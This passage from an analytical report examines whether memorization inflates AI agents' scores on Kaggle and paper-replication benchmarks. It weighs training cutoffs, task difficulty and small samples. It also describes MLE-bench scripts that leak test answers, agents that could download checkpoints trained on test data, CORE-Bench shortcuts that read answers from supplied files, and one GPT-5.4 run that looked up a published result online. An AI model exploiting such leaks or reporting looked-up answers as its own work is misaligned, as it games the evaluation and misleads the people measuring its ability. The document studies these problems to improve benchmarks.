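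The researchers ranked a sample of 10,000 training documents, including the 40 papers, for each question:

| Question type | Source paper ranked first | Source paper in the top three |
|---|---|---|
| Fill in the blanks | 77.5% | 100% |
| Multi-step question written by o4-mini | 17.5% | 25% |

For three-quarters of the multi-step questions, the source paper was not among the three most influential documents, even though the model had trained on it. This is probably because the model retained some of the paper's wording, which helps it complete a sentence from the abstract, but not a result in a form it could use to answer a differently worded problem. If so, accuracy would be about the same on papers the model had seen and papers it had not, and it would not fall for papers published after the training cutoff.

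The analysis has limits besides its small sample of 40 papers. When a question repeats most of a paper's abstract, the shared wording may raise the paper's estimated influence even if the model doesn't rely on memory to answer. The team also did not test whether removing the papers from the training data would lower the scores.

Zhang and colleagues stress that scores can stay flat across the cutoff even when there is contamination. But if the tested model could not use what it had read, its scores were not inflated, and the flat result correctly indicated no inflation. Zhang and Stadie interpret the study similarly. In their model, rewriting a question reduces how much memorized information the tested model can extract, and so reduces inflation itself. They add that a flat result still cannot show that a score is clean.

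Kaggle tasks share features with both kinds of question. Their descriptions stay close to the original web pages, so a model can easily recognize them, as with the blanked-out abstracts. But the agent also has to write working code and train a model, which takes many steps that it can't get from recalling a web page.

### A small difference in research forecasting

*Can Large Language Models Forecast What Researchers Study Next?* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026) shows how to report a time-split result with these problems in mind. Models received the machine learning literature on a topic up to a certain date and had to propose five research ideas. A forecast succeeded if at least one idea matched a paper posted in roughly the next four months. Because the whole experiment used past dates, a model might have trained on the papers it was supposed to predict.

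The team checked this for GPT-4.1 by comparing earlier forecasting periods, whose papers the model could have seen, with later ones. The success rate was 0.744 in the earlier periods and 0.728 in the later ones, a difference of 0.016 (95% interval −0.053 to 0.085). By the 2.8 rule, the true difference would have to be about 0.10 or more for the comparison to have at least an 80% chance of detecting it.

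Contamination could have added more than 0.085, the upper end of the published interval. Li and colleagues write that the interval "cannot bound the causal effect of contamination". It covers sampling error but not other differences between the two sets of periods, which differed in how many past papers the model received, how many later papers could count as a match, and perhaps how hard the topics were. If the later periods were easier by 0.05 for such reasons, the estimated effect of contamination would rise to 0.066, with an interval from about 0 to 0.135.

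They also point out that a stated cutoff does not show which documents a model was trained on, and that a result for GPT-4.1 does not rule out contamination in the other models they tested. They therefore do not describe the benchmark as free of contamination. For a future version, they propose recording the model, its instructions and its forecasts before the target papers exist. This would rule out memory of those papers without relying on a developer's stated cutoff.

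## Scores on older and newer Kaggle competitions

Agents do much better on older Kaggle competitions than on newer ones. In the most direct comparison, the best of five systems beat 47.6% of human entrants on older competitions and 14.0% on newer ones. Memorization probably explains only part of that gap. The older competitions were easier, and entrants in the newer ones had better tools. More than half of the newer competitions also ended before the training cutoff of the model that most of the systems used.

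### Early contrasts between old and new tasks

The pattern appeared as early as MLAgentBench, one of the first benchmarks for agents that do machine learning. It has 13 tasks, some from Kaggle, and each comes with a simple baseline program. An agent succeeds if it improves on the baseline by at least 10%.

*Benchmarking Large Language Models as AI Research Agents* (2023) reports that a GPT-4 agent's success rate was almost 90% on well-established older datasets, as low as 10% on recent Kaggle challenges, and zero on BabyLM, a new research challenge. In the 2024 version, *MLAgentBench*, Huang, Vora and colleagues compare agents built on seven models. The best, using Claude 3 Opus, had an average success rate of 37.5%, and rates ranged from 100% on older datasets to 0% on recent Kaggle challenges.

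These figures compare the best result on old tasks with the worst on new ones, so the averages must be closer together. Well-established datasets are also popular partly because simple methods work on them. The 2023 version describes the recent challenges as unavailable during the model's pretraining, while the 2024 version says only that they "potentially" came after it, presumably because some of the added models had later cutoffs.

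### MLE-bench medals by date

Chan and colleagues plot the medal rate on each MLE-bench competition against the date it ended. Agents won medals on competitions from 2013 to 2022 but rarely on later ones, which the researchers say are often more challenging.

Only three of the 75 competitions began after GPT-4o's training cutoff of October 2023, too few to compare scores from before and after the cutoff. All three began in 2024, and their tasks are to detect harmful brain activity in electrical recordings, grade student essays, and predict which of two chatbot answers a person will prefer.

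The decline also starts too early for GPT-4o's training cutoff to explain it. Five other competitions, including the Vesuvius Challenge, ended between January and August 2023. GPT-4o could have trained on their solutions, but they fall in the period when medals are rare.

Difficulty accounts for much of the decline. Chan and colleagues rate five of the eight competitions that ended after 2022 as high in complexity, three as medium and none as low. They rate 22 of the other 67 as low. If GPT-4o did as well on the three competitions after its cutoff as it did on others with the same ratings, its medal rate there would be about 4%, or one medal for every eight runs through all three. Winning no medals in 36 runs would still be unsurprising, because an agent tends to win repeatedly in a few competitions and never in the rest.

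### Kompete-bench

*KompeteAI* (Kulibaba, Pakhomov and colleagues, 2025) introduces Kompete-bench, a benchmark built to include recent competitions. It has 15 older competitions from MLE-bench's low-complexity group and 11 newer ones from 2024 and 2025. The paper dates the older group to 2014–2017, but its list includes a birdsong competition from 2013 and a practice competition from May 2022.

Kaggle grades the submissions on the original test data. The evaluation uses older competitions that still accept late entries, and datasets small enough to run cheaply. Each system ran three times per competition with a six-hour limit. Four of the systems used Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, and ML-Master used DeepSeek-R1.

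No system won a medal on the newer competitions, so the main measure is the percentage of human entrants that each system beat. A run without a valid submission counts as zero.

| System | Older competitions | Newer competitions | Newer competitions with no valid submission |
|---|---|---|---|
| KompeteAI | 47.6% | 14.0% | 4 of 11 |
| ML-Master | 41.2% | 10.4% | 3 of 11 |
| MLE-STAR | 37.3% | 7.6% | 4 of 11 |
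| RD-Agent | 35.0% | 6.9% | 5 of 11 |
| AIDE | 32.5% | 3.1% | 9 of 11 |

KompeteAI's gap between the older and newer groups is about 34 points, with a 95% interval of roughly 17 to 50, so it is too large to be chance. This interval accounts for variation between competitions, which is wide: scores in the older group range from 0% to 91%. The published margins, 1.5 points for the older group and 1.1 for the newer, cover only variation between runs.

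The absence of medals is weaker evidence. In a separate set of single runs, systems won real Kaggle medals on only one or two of the 15 older competitions. At that rate, a system would win nothing in 11 competitions between 21% and 47% of the time. Some of the older medals are also nearly impossible to win. In a competition on spotting cactuses in aerial photographs, even a bronze requires a perfect score. In one on identifying leaves, a gold requires a log loss of 0.00000, which means giving every correct answer with complete certainty. Some human entrants had probably found the labels.

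Failed runs explain a little of the gap. KompeteAI produced no valid submission on 4 of the newer competitions and 1 of the older ones. Excluding those five competitions, it beat 51% of entrants on the older competitions and 22% on the newer ones, which reduces the gap from 34 points to 29. Failures matter more for AIDE, which produced a valid submission on only two of the newer competitions.

### How many of the newer competitions postdate the models?

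Kulibaba and colleagues wanted recent competitions partly to reduce the risk that models had trained on the solutions, but they do not give the models' knowledge cutoffs. Google lists a cutoff of January 2025 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Six of the 11 newer competitions had ended by then, two ran from late 2024 into early 2025, and only the three from mid-2025 clearly came after the cutoff.

The paper's results for individual competitions allow a rough time split within the newer group. These are the average percentages of human entrants beaten by the four systems that used Gemini 2.5 Flash:

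| When the competition ran | Number | KompeteAI | MLE-STAR | RD-Agent | AIDE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ended in 2024 | 6 | 16.0% | 9.3% | 6.5% | 5.7% |
| Late 2024 to early 2025 | 2 | 9.5% | 5.0% | 7.0% | 0.0% |
| Mid-2025 | 3 | 13.0% | 10.7% | 7.3% | 0.0% |

KompeteAI scored 3 points higher on the six competitions that ended before the cutoff year than on the three from mid-2025, while two of the other systems scored slightly lower on the older ones. With so few competitions, the 95% interval for KompeteAI's difference runs from about −15 to 21 points. Still, most of KompeteAI's drop from 47.6% was already present on competitions that Gemini could have seen in training.

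Memory could still have a large effect on scores in the older group. The model may have memorized solutions from 2016 well and those from late 2024 hardly at all, since few write-ups of the late-2024 solutions existed by its cutoff. The split shows that competitions labeled "newer" in Kompete-bench are not necessarily unseen, and that the gap between its two groups does not measure how scores change at a cutoff.

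Kompete-bench can also be used to compare models with two different cutoffs. *TML-bench* (Pinchuk, 2026) lists July 2024 as the cutoff of a model derived from DeepSeek-R1, and R1's cutoff is probably the same. Two competitions ran between then and January 2025, one on misconceptions in mathematics and one on game-playing programs. KompeteAI averaged 15% on those two and 13% on the three from mid-2025, while ML-Master averaged 9% on both sets. The difference-in-differences estimate is therefore 2 points. It provides almost no evidence about memorization, because it is based on only five competitions and no system made a valid submission in two of them. A useful comparison would run both models in the same harness on many more dated competitions.

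### Easier tasks and weaker rivals

The two groups of competitions in Kompete-bench differ in difficulty by design. Chan and colleagues rate every older competition as low in complexity, meaning an experienced engineer could produce a sensible solution in under two hours, not counting training time. Kulibaba and colleagues also describe these tasks as straightforward. The newer competitions had large prizes and strong participation. Two of them, on essay grading and chatbot answers, are also in MLE-bench, where Chan and colleagues rate both as medium in complexity.

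That difference alone could produce a large gap. In the original MLE-bench experiments, o1-preview won medals in 34.3% of attempts at low-complexity competitions and 8.8% at medium ones, a ratio of almost 4. Nearly all of the competitions in both groups ended before 2024, so a cutoff cannot explain much of that ratio. The ratio between KompeteAI's 47.6% and 14.0% is 3.4. The two measures differ, but the comparison suggests that difficulty could account for most of the drop.

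Newer competitions also have different kinds of tasks. *Kolb-Based Experiential Learning for Generalist Agents with Human-Level Kaggle Data Science Performance* (2024), which presents the Agent K system, acknowledges that its tests lack recent featured competitions and notes that Kaggle has added more unconventional challenges. Kompete-bench's newer group includes a competition to recover the instruction given to a language model, a very different task from classifying photographs of cats and dogs.

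Human entrants also have better tools in newer competitions. The same paper points out that Agent K could use MaxViT, an image network from September 2022, in a competition that ended months or years earlier. Entrants at the time had nothing comparable, so an agent can beat them without any memory of the competition. In a 2025 competition, entrants have the same networks and software libraries as the agent, and many also use language models. Kulibaba and colleagues chose recent competitions largely for this reason. They add that leading teams use outside datasets and generate synthetic training data much more effectively than the agents they tested.

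Because the measure is relative to other entrants, a slightly worse score can mean a much lower rank. In the essay-grading competition, the bronze threshold (0.83471) and the gold threshold (0.83583) differ by only 0.00112. Public notebooks can strengthen this effect. Suppose 60% of entrants submit a copy of one popular notebook that scores 0.800, and 15% score below it. An agent would beat at most 15% of the field with a score of 0.799, but at least 75% with a score of 0.801. If sharing good notebooks has become more common, an equally capable agent would beat fewer people in newer competitions.

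None of these explanations rules out memorization. A model that remembered the winning approach to an easy 2016 competition would also beat many of its entrants. But the comparison cannot separate that benefit from the others, which clearly exist.

### Rebuilt test sets and real Kaggle submissions

Kaggle graded submissions to both the older and newer competitions in Kompete-bench, so differences in test data cannot explain the gap in scores between them. Such differences matter when comparing MLE-bench medal rates with results from real competitions, because MLE-bench rebuilds most of its test sets from public training data.

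Kulibaba and colleagues tested the effect on their 15 older competitions. They compared the medals that six combinations of system and model would have won on MLE-bench's test data with those they would have won on Kaggle's own. With 15 competitions, each medal is worth 6.7 percentage points, so the table gives counts:

| System and model | Medals on MLE-bench's test data | Medals on Kaggle's test data | Competitions with both |
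|---|---|---|---|
| AIDE, o1-preview | 3 (20%) | 1 (7%) | 0 |
| RD-Agent, o1-preview | 4 (27%) | 2 (13%) | 1 |
| AIDE, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2 (13%) | 1 (7%) | 0 |
| RD-Agent, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2 (13%) | 1 (7%) | 0 |
| ML-Master, DeepSeek-R1 | 4 (27%) | 2 (13%) | 1 |
| MLE-STAR, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3 (20%) | 2 (13%) | 1 |
| **Total** | **18** | **9** | **3** |

The researchers conclude that MLE-bench substantially inflates medal rates. All six rows support this conclusion, but each comes from a single run, and the medal counts are very small. For AIDE with o1-preview, the rates of 20% and 7% represent three medals and one medal.

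Across the table, there are 15 cases of a medal only on MLE-bench's data and 6 of a medal only on Kaggle's. If these cases were independent, a split at least that uneven would occur by chance about 8% of the time. The evidence is weaker than that because the systems attempted the same competitions and some shared a model. Three of the six combinations won their only Kaggle medal in a competition where they missed one on MLE-bench's data. If MLE-bench were simply more lenient, an agent good enough for a Kaggle medal would usually win one there too, so the mismatch suggests a lot of random variation.

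Random variation alone can raise medal rates. For the leaf competition, Kaggle's test set has 594 images, while MLE-bench's, a 10% split of the training data, has 99. Suppose a medal requires 90% accuracy and an agent's true accuracy is 88%. The agent would reach 90% by luck about a third of the time on a test set of 100 images, but almost never on one of 10,000. A good agent can also miss a medal through bad luck, but most agents in these experiments were below most medal thresholds, so a noisy test would add more medals than it removed.

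A random split may also be easier than the original test. For example, if several photographs show the same animal, some may end up in the training data and others in the test set. To guard against such problems, Chan and colleagues left out competitions whose original training and test data came from different distributions, and they checked that sample and gold-medal submissions gave results consistent with the human leaderboard. The agents have about 10% less labeled data to train on than the human entrants had, which puts them at a disadvantage.

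An advantage from rebuilt test data is separate from score inflation from memorization, because a model that had never seen anything about the competition would benefit just as much. It can still distort comparisons between older and newer competitions. If AIDE wins 20% of medals on old competitions with rebuilt test sets and none on live ones, the apparent drop is 20 points, but it would be 7 points if Kaggle graded both.

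### Test answers within the agent's reach

Rebuilt test sets also create the risk that *CoMind* describes, in which an agent downloads a published model checkpoint trained on what is now the test data. Such checkpoints accumulate over years, so a competition that has just opened has almost none.

A comparison of older and newer tasks could therefore show higher scores on the older ones, which a researcher could mistake for memorization by the language model. Blocking downloads prevents this, but agents would also lose access to legitimate pretrained networks unless the benchmark supplied them.

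Some of MLE-bench's own files contain the answers. Brilliantov and colleagues repaired four of the preparation scripts that turn Kaggle's data into tasks. Three of these scripts leak test answers:

- For a competition on finding structures in kidney tissue, the script copies the outlines that the agent has to predict into the test folder.
- For one on locating smartphones, it deletes the file of true positions but leaves the log of the reference receiver from which those positions came.
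- For one on recognizing gestures, it supplies test files with the correct gesture labels still inside.

The remaining script, for the competition on magnetic interactions between atoms, has the opposite fault. It leaves out the three-dimensional structures of the test molecules, which Kaggle gave to the human entrants, and the task may be impossible without them.

All four competitions date from 2022 or earlier, so when competitions are split by date, these faults affect scores only in the older group. If an agent used all three leaks to win medals it would otherwise have missed, its medal rate would rise by 4 percentage points on the full benchmark and by 10 on the 30-competition subset that Brilliantov and colleagues use. The benchmark's maintainers have documented the faults but postponed repairs to avoid invalidating earlier leaderboard results. The scripts were still unrepaired in October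 2026.

The leaks do not explain the high medal rates of recent agents. With the four tasks repaired, Malena, using GLM 5.2, still won medals in 62.5% of its attempts on the 30 competitions. This result does not show how much the model remembered about the competitions.

### CoMind in eight live competitions

Live competitions protect best against memorization because nobody has yet published the winning solutions. The CoMind team entered its agent, which uses OpenAI's o4-mini, in eight live competitions and submitted the agent's predictions directly to Kaggle. On average, the agent ranked ahead of 92.6% of the other entrants.

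The last column below shows which medal, if any, CoMind's rank at the time would earn under MLE-bench's thresholds. Kaggle does not award medals in all of these competitions.

| Competition | Rank | Teams | Top | Medal level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Playground S5E9 | 4 | 1,966 | 0.2% | Gold |
| Impostor Hunt | 26 | 1,037 | 2.5% | Silver |
| RSNA Aneurysm | 35 | 788 | 4.4% | Silver |
| MABe Behavior | 3 | 51 | 5.9% | Gold |
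| China Real Estate | 43 | 437 | 9.8% | Silver |
| ARIEL 2025 | 90 | 827 | 10.9% | Bronze |
| Diamond Price | 8 | 67 | 11.9% | Silver |
| DIG4BIO Raman | 22 | 167 | 13.2% | Silver |

All eight ranks would have been good enough for a medal, whereas CoMind's medal rate on the 75 competitions in MLE-bench was 36%. Subtracting the medal rate on new tasks from the rate on old ones would give an inflation of −64 points, which makes no sense as an estimate of memorization because the two sets of competitions are not comparable. Several of the live competitions had few entrants, and some look like the Community Competitions that Chan and colleagues left out of MLE-bench.

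The ranks are also provisional, because entrants keep improving until the deadline and the live leaderboard uses only the public portion of the test set. Third place among 51 teams is weak evidence of where the same submission would finish after hundreds more had joined.

CoMind's results look very different from those on Kompete-bench, where the best system beat 14% of entrants. The main reason is probably that CoMind could read the code and discussions other contestants had posted, while Kulibaba and colleagues blocked their systems from any information about solutions to the target competition. CoMind started from strong public notebooks and improved on the best of them in five of the eight competitions. If many entrants submit the same public notebook, an agent that starts from it and makes a small improvement will pass all of them.

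CoMind had the same kind of access on MLE-bench, limited to material from before each deadline, so its medal rate there also reflects other people's work. The live results are good evidence that an agent can build on current public code in competitions its model has never seen, but they do not show how well o4-mini would do alone.

### A benchmark with only new competitions

Pinchuk's TML-bench uses only recent tasks. Its four competitions all use tabular data: one on which bank customers will leave, one on visitor numbers in the German city of Würzburg, and two from Kaggle's monthly practice series. By Pinchuk's account, the earliest opened in late October 2025. The ten models tested have downloadable weights and stated cutoffs between October 2023 and June 2025, at least four months before the first competition opened.

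Agents have no internet access and work for 4, 10 or 20 minutes. For each combination of model, competition and time limit, Pinchuk takes the median score of the first five successful runs, graded on labels the agent cannot see. Running the whole suite once costs about $10, far less than running MLE-bench once.

The final scores are relative. Within each competition and time limit, the best model gets 1 and the worst gets 0:

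*normalized score = (model's result − worst result) / (best result − worst result)*

TML-bench's scoring formula ranks the ten models against one another but doesn't measure their absolute ability. If all ten improved, their scores could stay the same. The formula can also magnify trivial differences. In one practice competition with a 20-minute limit, many models' median errors were within a few ten-thousandths of one another, near 0.0562. TML-bench does not compare agents with human entrants, and it includes no older competitions.

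A benchmark with only new competitions cannot measure score inflation from memorization, because a model cannot have memorized tasks it has never seen. If an agent wins medals in 30% of new competitions, its medal rate on older ones could be heavily inflated or not inflated at all.

The 30% may be all that matters to someone who wants to know what an agent can do. A developer deciding whether a model can automate research would learn more from a good set of new tasks than from an old score and an estimate of its inflation. But the new tasks would have to resemble that research, and four tables of data with a 20-minute limit resemble little of it. A new competition can also closely resemble older tasks. For example, predicting which bank customers will leave is a very common exercise.

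Once entrants have published their solutions to the TML-bench competitions, models with cutoffs in 2026 can train on those solutions. The competitions can then no longer serve as unseen tasks for those models, but they become useful for measuring inflation. Pinchuk's ten models already have scores from before the exposure, and researchers could run newer models on the same four competitions in the same harness. They would also need competitions that began after the newer models' cutoffs, to distinguish memorization from general improvement.

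## Evidence from benchmarks that replicate published research

Replication benchmarks provide much weaker evidence about score inflation than Kaggle competitions do. Their developers have mostly argued that the models they tested could not have memorized the papers because the models' training data predates them, but this argument no longer holds for current models. One related benchmark compares papers from before and after the training cutoff, but it has too few tasks to rule out a large effect.

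### What a model could remember

Remembering a paper's original code could help an agent reimplement the paper, because the code includes details that the paper leaves out, such as how to clean the data. When an agent is given the code to rerun, remembering the reported results could let it give the answer even if it never got the code to run.

### PaperBench

*PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) has agents reimplement 20 papers from ICML 2024, a leading machine learning conference. The agent receives the paper and some clarifications from its authors, then writes a repository with a script that reproduces the experiments. The OpenAI team runs the script on a fresh machine, which helps distinguish results the code produced from numbers the agent typed in.

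The team wrote a grading rubric for each paper with one of its authors. The 20 rubrics contain 8,316 pass-or-fail requirements, arranged as trees. Some requirements check that the code for an experiment looks correct, some that the experiment ran, and some that its results match the paper's. A language model judges each requirement, and each branch of the tree gets the weighted average of the scores below it:

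*branch score = (w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + …) / (w₁ + w₂ + …)*

If a paper has two main experiments with weights of 3 and 1, an agent that scores 40% on the first and 80% on the second gets an overall score of (3 × 40 + 1 × 80) / 4, or 50%. Correct code earns credit even if it never runs, so an agent could gain points by reproducing fragments it remembers from the authors' repository.

Starace and colleagues list contamination as a limitation. The original code for nearly all of the papers is online, so models "may have internalized solutions, resulting in inflated performance". They consider the models of the time "most likely not affected" because the papers were recent, but warn that future models might be. They report no test of either claim in the main text.

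The benchmark's rules address only code that agents look up during a run. Agents may browse the web, but not the authors' repository or other known replications. The team searched the logs for their addresses and gave a score of zero to the 10 of 646 runs that had used them.

Some of the papers may also have been in the training data of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which had the best score in the main experiment (21.0%). Its training cutoff is April 2024. Submissions to ICML 2024 closed in early February 2024, and researchers often post papers and code before a conference.

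However, models with later cutoffs did not consistently score higher. DeepSeek-R1, whose cutoff is probably July 2024, scored 6.0%, while o1, with a cutoff of October 2023, scored 13.2%. General ability mattered more than exposure, although memory could still have had a smaller effect. Inflation cannot exceed the score itself, so it was at most 21 points for these agents. The team found that the original repositories are often incomplete or contain bugs, so even perfect recall of their code would not earn full marks.

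### An argument from dates

*Paper2Code* (Seo, Baek and colleagues, 2025) presents PaperCoder, a system that plans a repository, works out what each file must do, and writes the files in order. The researchers tested it on 90 papers, 30 each from the 2024 ICML, ICLR and NeurIPS conferences. A language model scored the generated code from 1 to 5.

Seo and colleagues argue that contamination probably had little effect on their results, because their main models, o3-mini and GPT-4o, have a knowledge cutoff of October 2023 and the papers and repositories date from 2024. They acknowledge they cannot rule out indirect exposure.

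Even for those two models, the argument does not fully hold for papers from ICLR 2024. Submissions to that conference closed in late September 2023, so these papers existed in some form before the cutoff. Some may have been online as preprints, perhaps with code. The argument is stronger for papers from the other two conferences, which had later deadlines.

It does not cover all the models that the researchers tested, either. They also ran PaperCoder on PaperBench Code-Dev, a cheaper version of PaperBench that grades only the code and does not run it. The table adds each developer's stated cutoff:

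| Model | Training cutoff | PaperCoder's score |
|---|---|---|
| o1 | October 2023 | 38.3% |
| o3-mini | October 2023 | 45.1% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | April 2024 | 51.1% |
| o3 | June 2024 | 60.9% |

The two models with later cutoffs scored higher, as they would if memory of the ICML papers had helped them. Seo and colleagues attribute o3's lead to better reasoning and coding, which is the more likely explanation. But the dates do not rule out memory for o3, because its cutoff is four months after the ICML submission deadline. For models with cutoffs in 2025 or 2026, the dates do not rule out memory of any paper in either benchmark.

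Another of the paper's experiments could be adapted to test for memorization. The researchers removed the methodology section from 30 papers and had PaperCoder, using o3-mini, implement them. Its average score fell from 4.26 to 3.75. A model can fill in the missing method only by inferring it from the rest of the paper or by remembering it. If a newer model remembered the original code, removing the section should lower its score less on papers from before its training cutoff than on later ones. The experiment didn't make this comparison, so it mainly shows that o3-mini relied on the text it was given.

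### Rediscovering published findings

*FIRE-Bench* gives an agent a research question from a published study, and the agent has to design and run its own experiments to answer it. It is not strictly a replication benchmark, because the agent isn't given the paper. In one task, the agent has to find out how a model's accuracy depends on where the relevant information appears in a long input. The published study found that accuracy is highest when the information is at the beginning or end. A language model breaks the agent's conclusion and the published one into separate claims and compares them. The score, called F₁, combines the share of the agent's claims that are correct with the share of published claims that the agent found.

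Remembering the published finding could therefore raise an agent's score. The FIRE-Bench team argues that the design limits this, since an agent must still write code, run it and draw conclusions from the output. But the benchmark grades only the final conclusion, so an agent could state the remembered finding regardless of what its own experiment showed.

The benchmark's main set has 30 tasks. The team split them by difficulty and by each model's cutoff, which it gives as the start of June 2024 for o4-mini and the end of September 2024 for GPT-5. Both models ran in the same harness, OpenHands. The table gives average F₁ scores, with the number of tasks in parentheses:

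| Difficulty | o4-mini, before cutoff | o4-mini, after cutoff | GPT-5, before cutoff | GPT-5, after cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 58.9 (2) | 42.1 (5) | 62.3 (6) | 61.6 (1) |
| Medium | 31.9 (5) | 33.6 (8) | 44.5 (7) | 23.1 (6) |
| Hard | 15.4 (2) | 24.8 (8) | 22.6 (5) | 31.0 (5) |

GPT-5 averaged about 15 points higher on the older papers before adjusting for difficulty. More than half of that gap comes from the mix of tasks, since six of the seven easy tasks predate the model's cutoff. Weighting each difficulty level by its total number of tasks reduces the gap to about 7 points (95% interval roughly −9 to 22). With the same weighting, o4-mini's gap is about zero (roughly −13 to 13).

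The team reasonably concludes that there is no strong sign of contamination, but that this does not prove its absence. GPT-5 averaged 44 on the older papers, and at the upper end of its interval, memory would account for half of that score.

Researchers could also use the data to compare the two models. Nine of the 30 tasks fall between their training cutoffs, so GPT-5 could have trained on those papers but o4-mini could not. The remaining problem is again the small number of tasks. If the two models' scores on a task have a correlation of 0.7, comparing the nine tasks between the cutoffs with the 12 after both would reliably detect only an effect of about 16 points or more.

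Results for individual tasks are weak evidence against simple recall. The best score the team highlights, 91.7, was on the task about long inputs, which comes from a very well-known paper. But o4-mini's three runs on that task averaged 57.0 with a standard deviation of 40.5, and a model that could reliably recall the finding should have reported it every time.

### Rerunning code in CORE-Bench

*CORE-Bench* (Siegel, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) tests whether agents can get a paper's own code to run. It uses 90 papers in computer science, medicine and social science, all with working code on the website CodeOcean. Half of the papers are used for testing. At the hardest level, the agent gets the code, the data and a file of basic instructions. It has to install the necessary software, find the right command, and answer questions about the output, such as "Report the test accuracy of the neural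 network after epoch 10."

The researchers ran each paper's code three times to establish the correct answers. An agent must answer every question about a paper correctly to pass the task. For the few questions whose answers vary between runs, the agent's answer must fall within a range calculated from the three results.

These rules make it harder to pass from memory, because a paper may report a network's final accuracy but not its accuracy after the tenth round of training. A paper may also round a number that the code prints in full, and most questions originally required an exact match. Siegel and colleagues do not test for memorized answers but suggest that regularly updating the tasks could reduce concerns about contamination.

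GPT-4o's results on CORE-Bench limit how much it could have answered from memory. In CORE-Agent, the benchmark's own harness, GPT-4o passed 60.0% of tasks when it received the output of a successful run, but 21.5% at the hardest level. In AutoGPT, a general-purpose harness, it passed 6.7% at the hardest level, or 3 of the 45 tasks. A model that knew the answers could have reported them in either harness without running anything. The limit is approximate because AutoGPT sometimes failed to produce a properly formatted report.

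### Answers in the task files

By 2026, the best agents were passing nearly every task. In *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) examined agents' logs to check whether the high scores were genuine. They found errors in 15 of the 45 tasks at the hardest level, including wrong reference answers, unclear questions and data that was no longer available. In 20 tasks, four of which also had errors, an agent could get the answer from an existing file with little or no work.

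In one of these tasks, the agent has to report how many counterarguments researchers made in defense of their study, but it could get the answer by counting the matching rows in a supplied data file. In another, an agent could guess the label of a blue line in a plot from the order in which a common plotting library assigns colors. These shortcuts do not require memory of the paper, so the gain from them is not score inflation from memorization.

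Nadgir and colleagues removed 16 tasks, repaired 15 and added 10, for a total of 39. Scores stayed high on the corrected version. The best agent, Claude Opus 4.6 in CORE-Agent, passed all 39 tasks, so it did not need the shortcuts to do well.

Agents in this study also had full web access, which gave them another way to find published results. In one run, GPT-5.4 could not find its input data because the links were broken. It searched for the paper's results online and submitted a number from the wrong experimental condition. A number recalled from training could also come from the wrong condition.

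A remembered answer can be easier to detect in the logs than a remembered Kaggle strategy. If an agent reports the right number but no step in its log produced it, the number must have come from somewhere else. The researchers looked for such cases, attributed them to guesses or existing files, and removed those tasks. Answers recalled from training would have ended up in the same group, so the corrections may have removed some memorized answers too, but the study does not count them separately.

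The harness comparison only loosely limits how much memorization could have raised a newer model's score. With medium reasoning effort, GPT-5.4 passed 94.9% of the corrected tasks in Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding harness, and 51.3% in CORE-Agent. Most of the difference must come from what the agent did during the run, since the model and whatever it had memorized were the same. The comparison doesn't show how many of the tasks the model passed in both harnesses involved some recall.

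### The same agents in other fields

Nadgir and colleagues also assembled 19 tasks from other parts of science: ten from engineering, five from physics, two from economics and two from computer science. They ran 12 versions of Codex CLI on both sets. The table gives the eight that used its default settings, with 95% intervals in parentheses:

| Model (reasoning effort) | Corrected CORE-Bench, 39 tasks | Other fields, 19 tasks |
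|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (medium) | 84.6% (70.3–92.8) | 89.5% (68.6–97.1) |
| GPT-5.1 (medium) | 87.2% (73.3–94.4) | 94.7% (75.4–99.1) |
| GPT-5.2 (medium) | 94.9% (83.1–98.6) | 100% (83.2–100) |
| GPT-5.3-Codex (medium) | 97.4% (86.8–99.5) | 89.5% (68.6–97.1) |
| GPT-5.4 (low) | 92.3% (79.7–97.3) | 84.2% (62.4–94.5) |
| GPT-5.4 (medium) | 94.9% (83.1–98.6) | 89.5% (68.6–97.1) |
| GPT-5.4 (high) | 97.4% (86.8–99.5) | 89.5% (68.6–97.1) |
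| GPT-5.4 (extra high) | 97.4% (86.8–99.5) | 100% (83.2–100) |

The other four versions used GPT-5.4 with different limits on the number of helper agents. They scored between 92.3% and 97.4% on the corrected benchmark and between 84.2% and 94.7% on the other fields.

Across all 12 versions, the average is 94.0% on the corrected benchmark and 90.8% on the other fields. Because there are so few tasks, the 95% interval around the 3-point difference extends up to about 15 points in either direction. Averaging over 12 versions does not narrow the interval much if they tend to fail the same tasks.

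The 19 tasks cannot be assumed to be unseen. The researchers wrote an initial pool of 30 in 2024, alongside the original benchmark. They later removed 17 and added six, so at least 13 of the final 19 come from that pool. FIRE-Bench gives September 2024 as GPT-5's cutoff, so the papers behind both the 19 tasks and the original benchmark could be in its training data, and memorization could have raised its scores equally on both.

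The comparison is better suited to detecting score inflation that arises when developers adjust their agents to a published benchmark or models train on its questions and answers. Either could have happened with the 29 surviving original tasks, but both are less likely for the tasks from other fields, which were not part of the 2024 benchmark. The similar scores are some evidence against a large advantage from either.

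### Papers published after every cutoff

*BioStudyBench* (Li, Karim and Gensbigler, 2026) uses only new material, as TML-bench does for Kaggle. Its 25 tasks come from biomedical papers first published between July and September 2026. The eight models it tested have stated cutoffs from September 2025 to June 2026, so all eight could have trained on the code for every paper in PaperBench and Paper2Code, but probably not on these biomedical papers.

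The researchers were stricter about dates than Seo and colleagues. They dated each paper by its first appearance anywhere, including as a preprint, and excluded 95 candidates that had appeared online before the period began.

Each agent gets a neutral research question and the name of a public data source. It has to download the data, analyze it and report its findings, using search tools that return only material from before the cutoff. A numerical answer passes if it falls within the paper's 95% confidence interval. When a finding has no number to match, the answer needs the right direction and statistical significance.

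Li and colleagues also had each model answer without data or tools. The models passed between 24% and 51% of the tasks without them, compared with 56% to 95% with them. The models had probably not seen the papers, so most of their correct answers without data must have been guesses based on general knowledge.

In a larger experiment on such guesses, researchers gave GPT-6 Sol only the research questions from 2,131 papers published after its cutoff. The model reported no knowledge of 85% of the findings. Yet when a paper had found an effect, the model predicted the right direction and significance 83% of the time. About half of its numerical guesses fell within the paper's confidence interval.

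Asking a model for a published finding is an unreliable test for contamination, because the model may guess correctly. Here the model succeeded 83% of the time on papers it had probably never seen, a rate that would look like strong evidence of memorization if the papers were older. When a paper had found no effect, the model still predicted a significant one 61% of the time, which also suggests it was guessing, since the literature it was trained on favors positive results.

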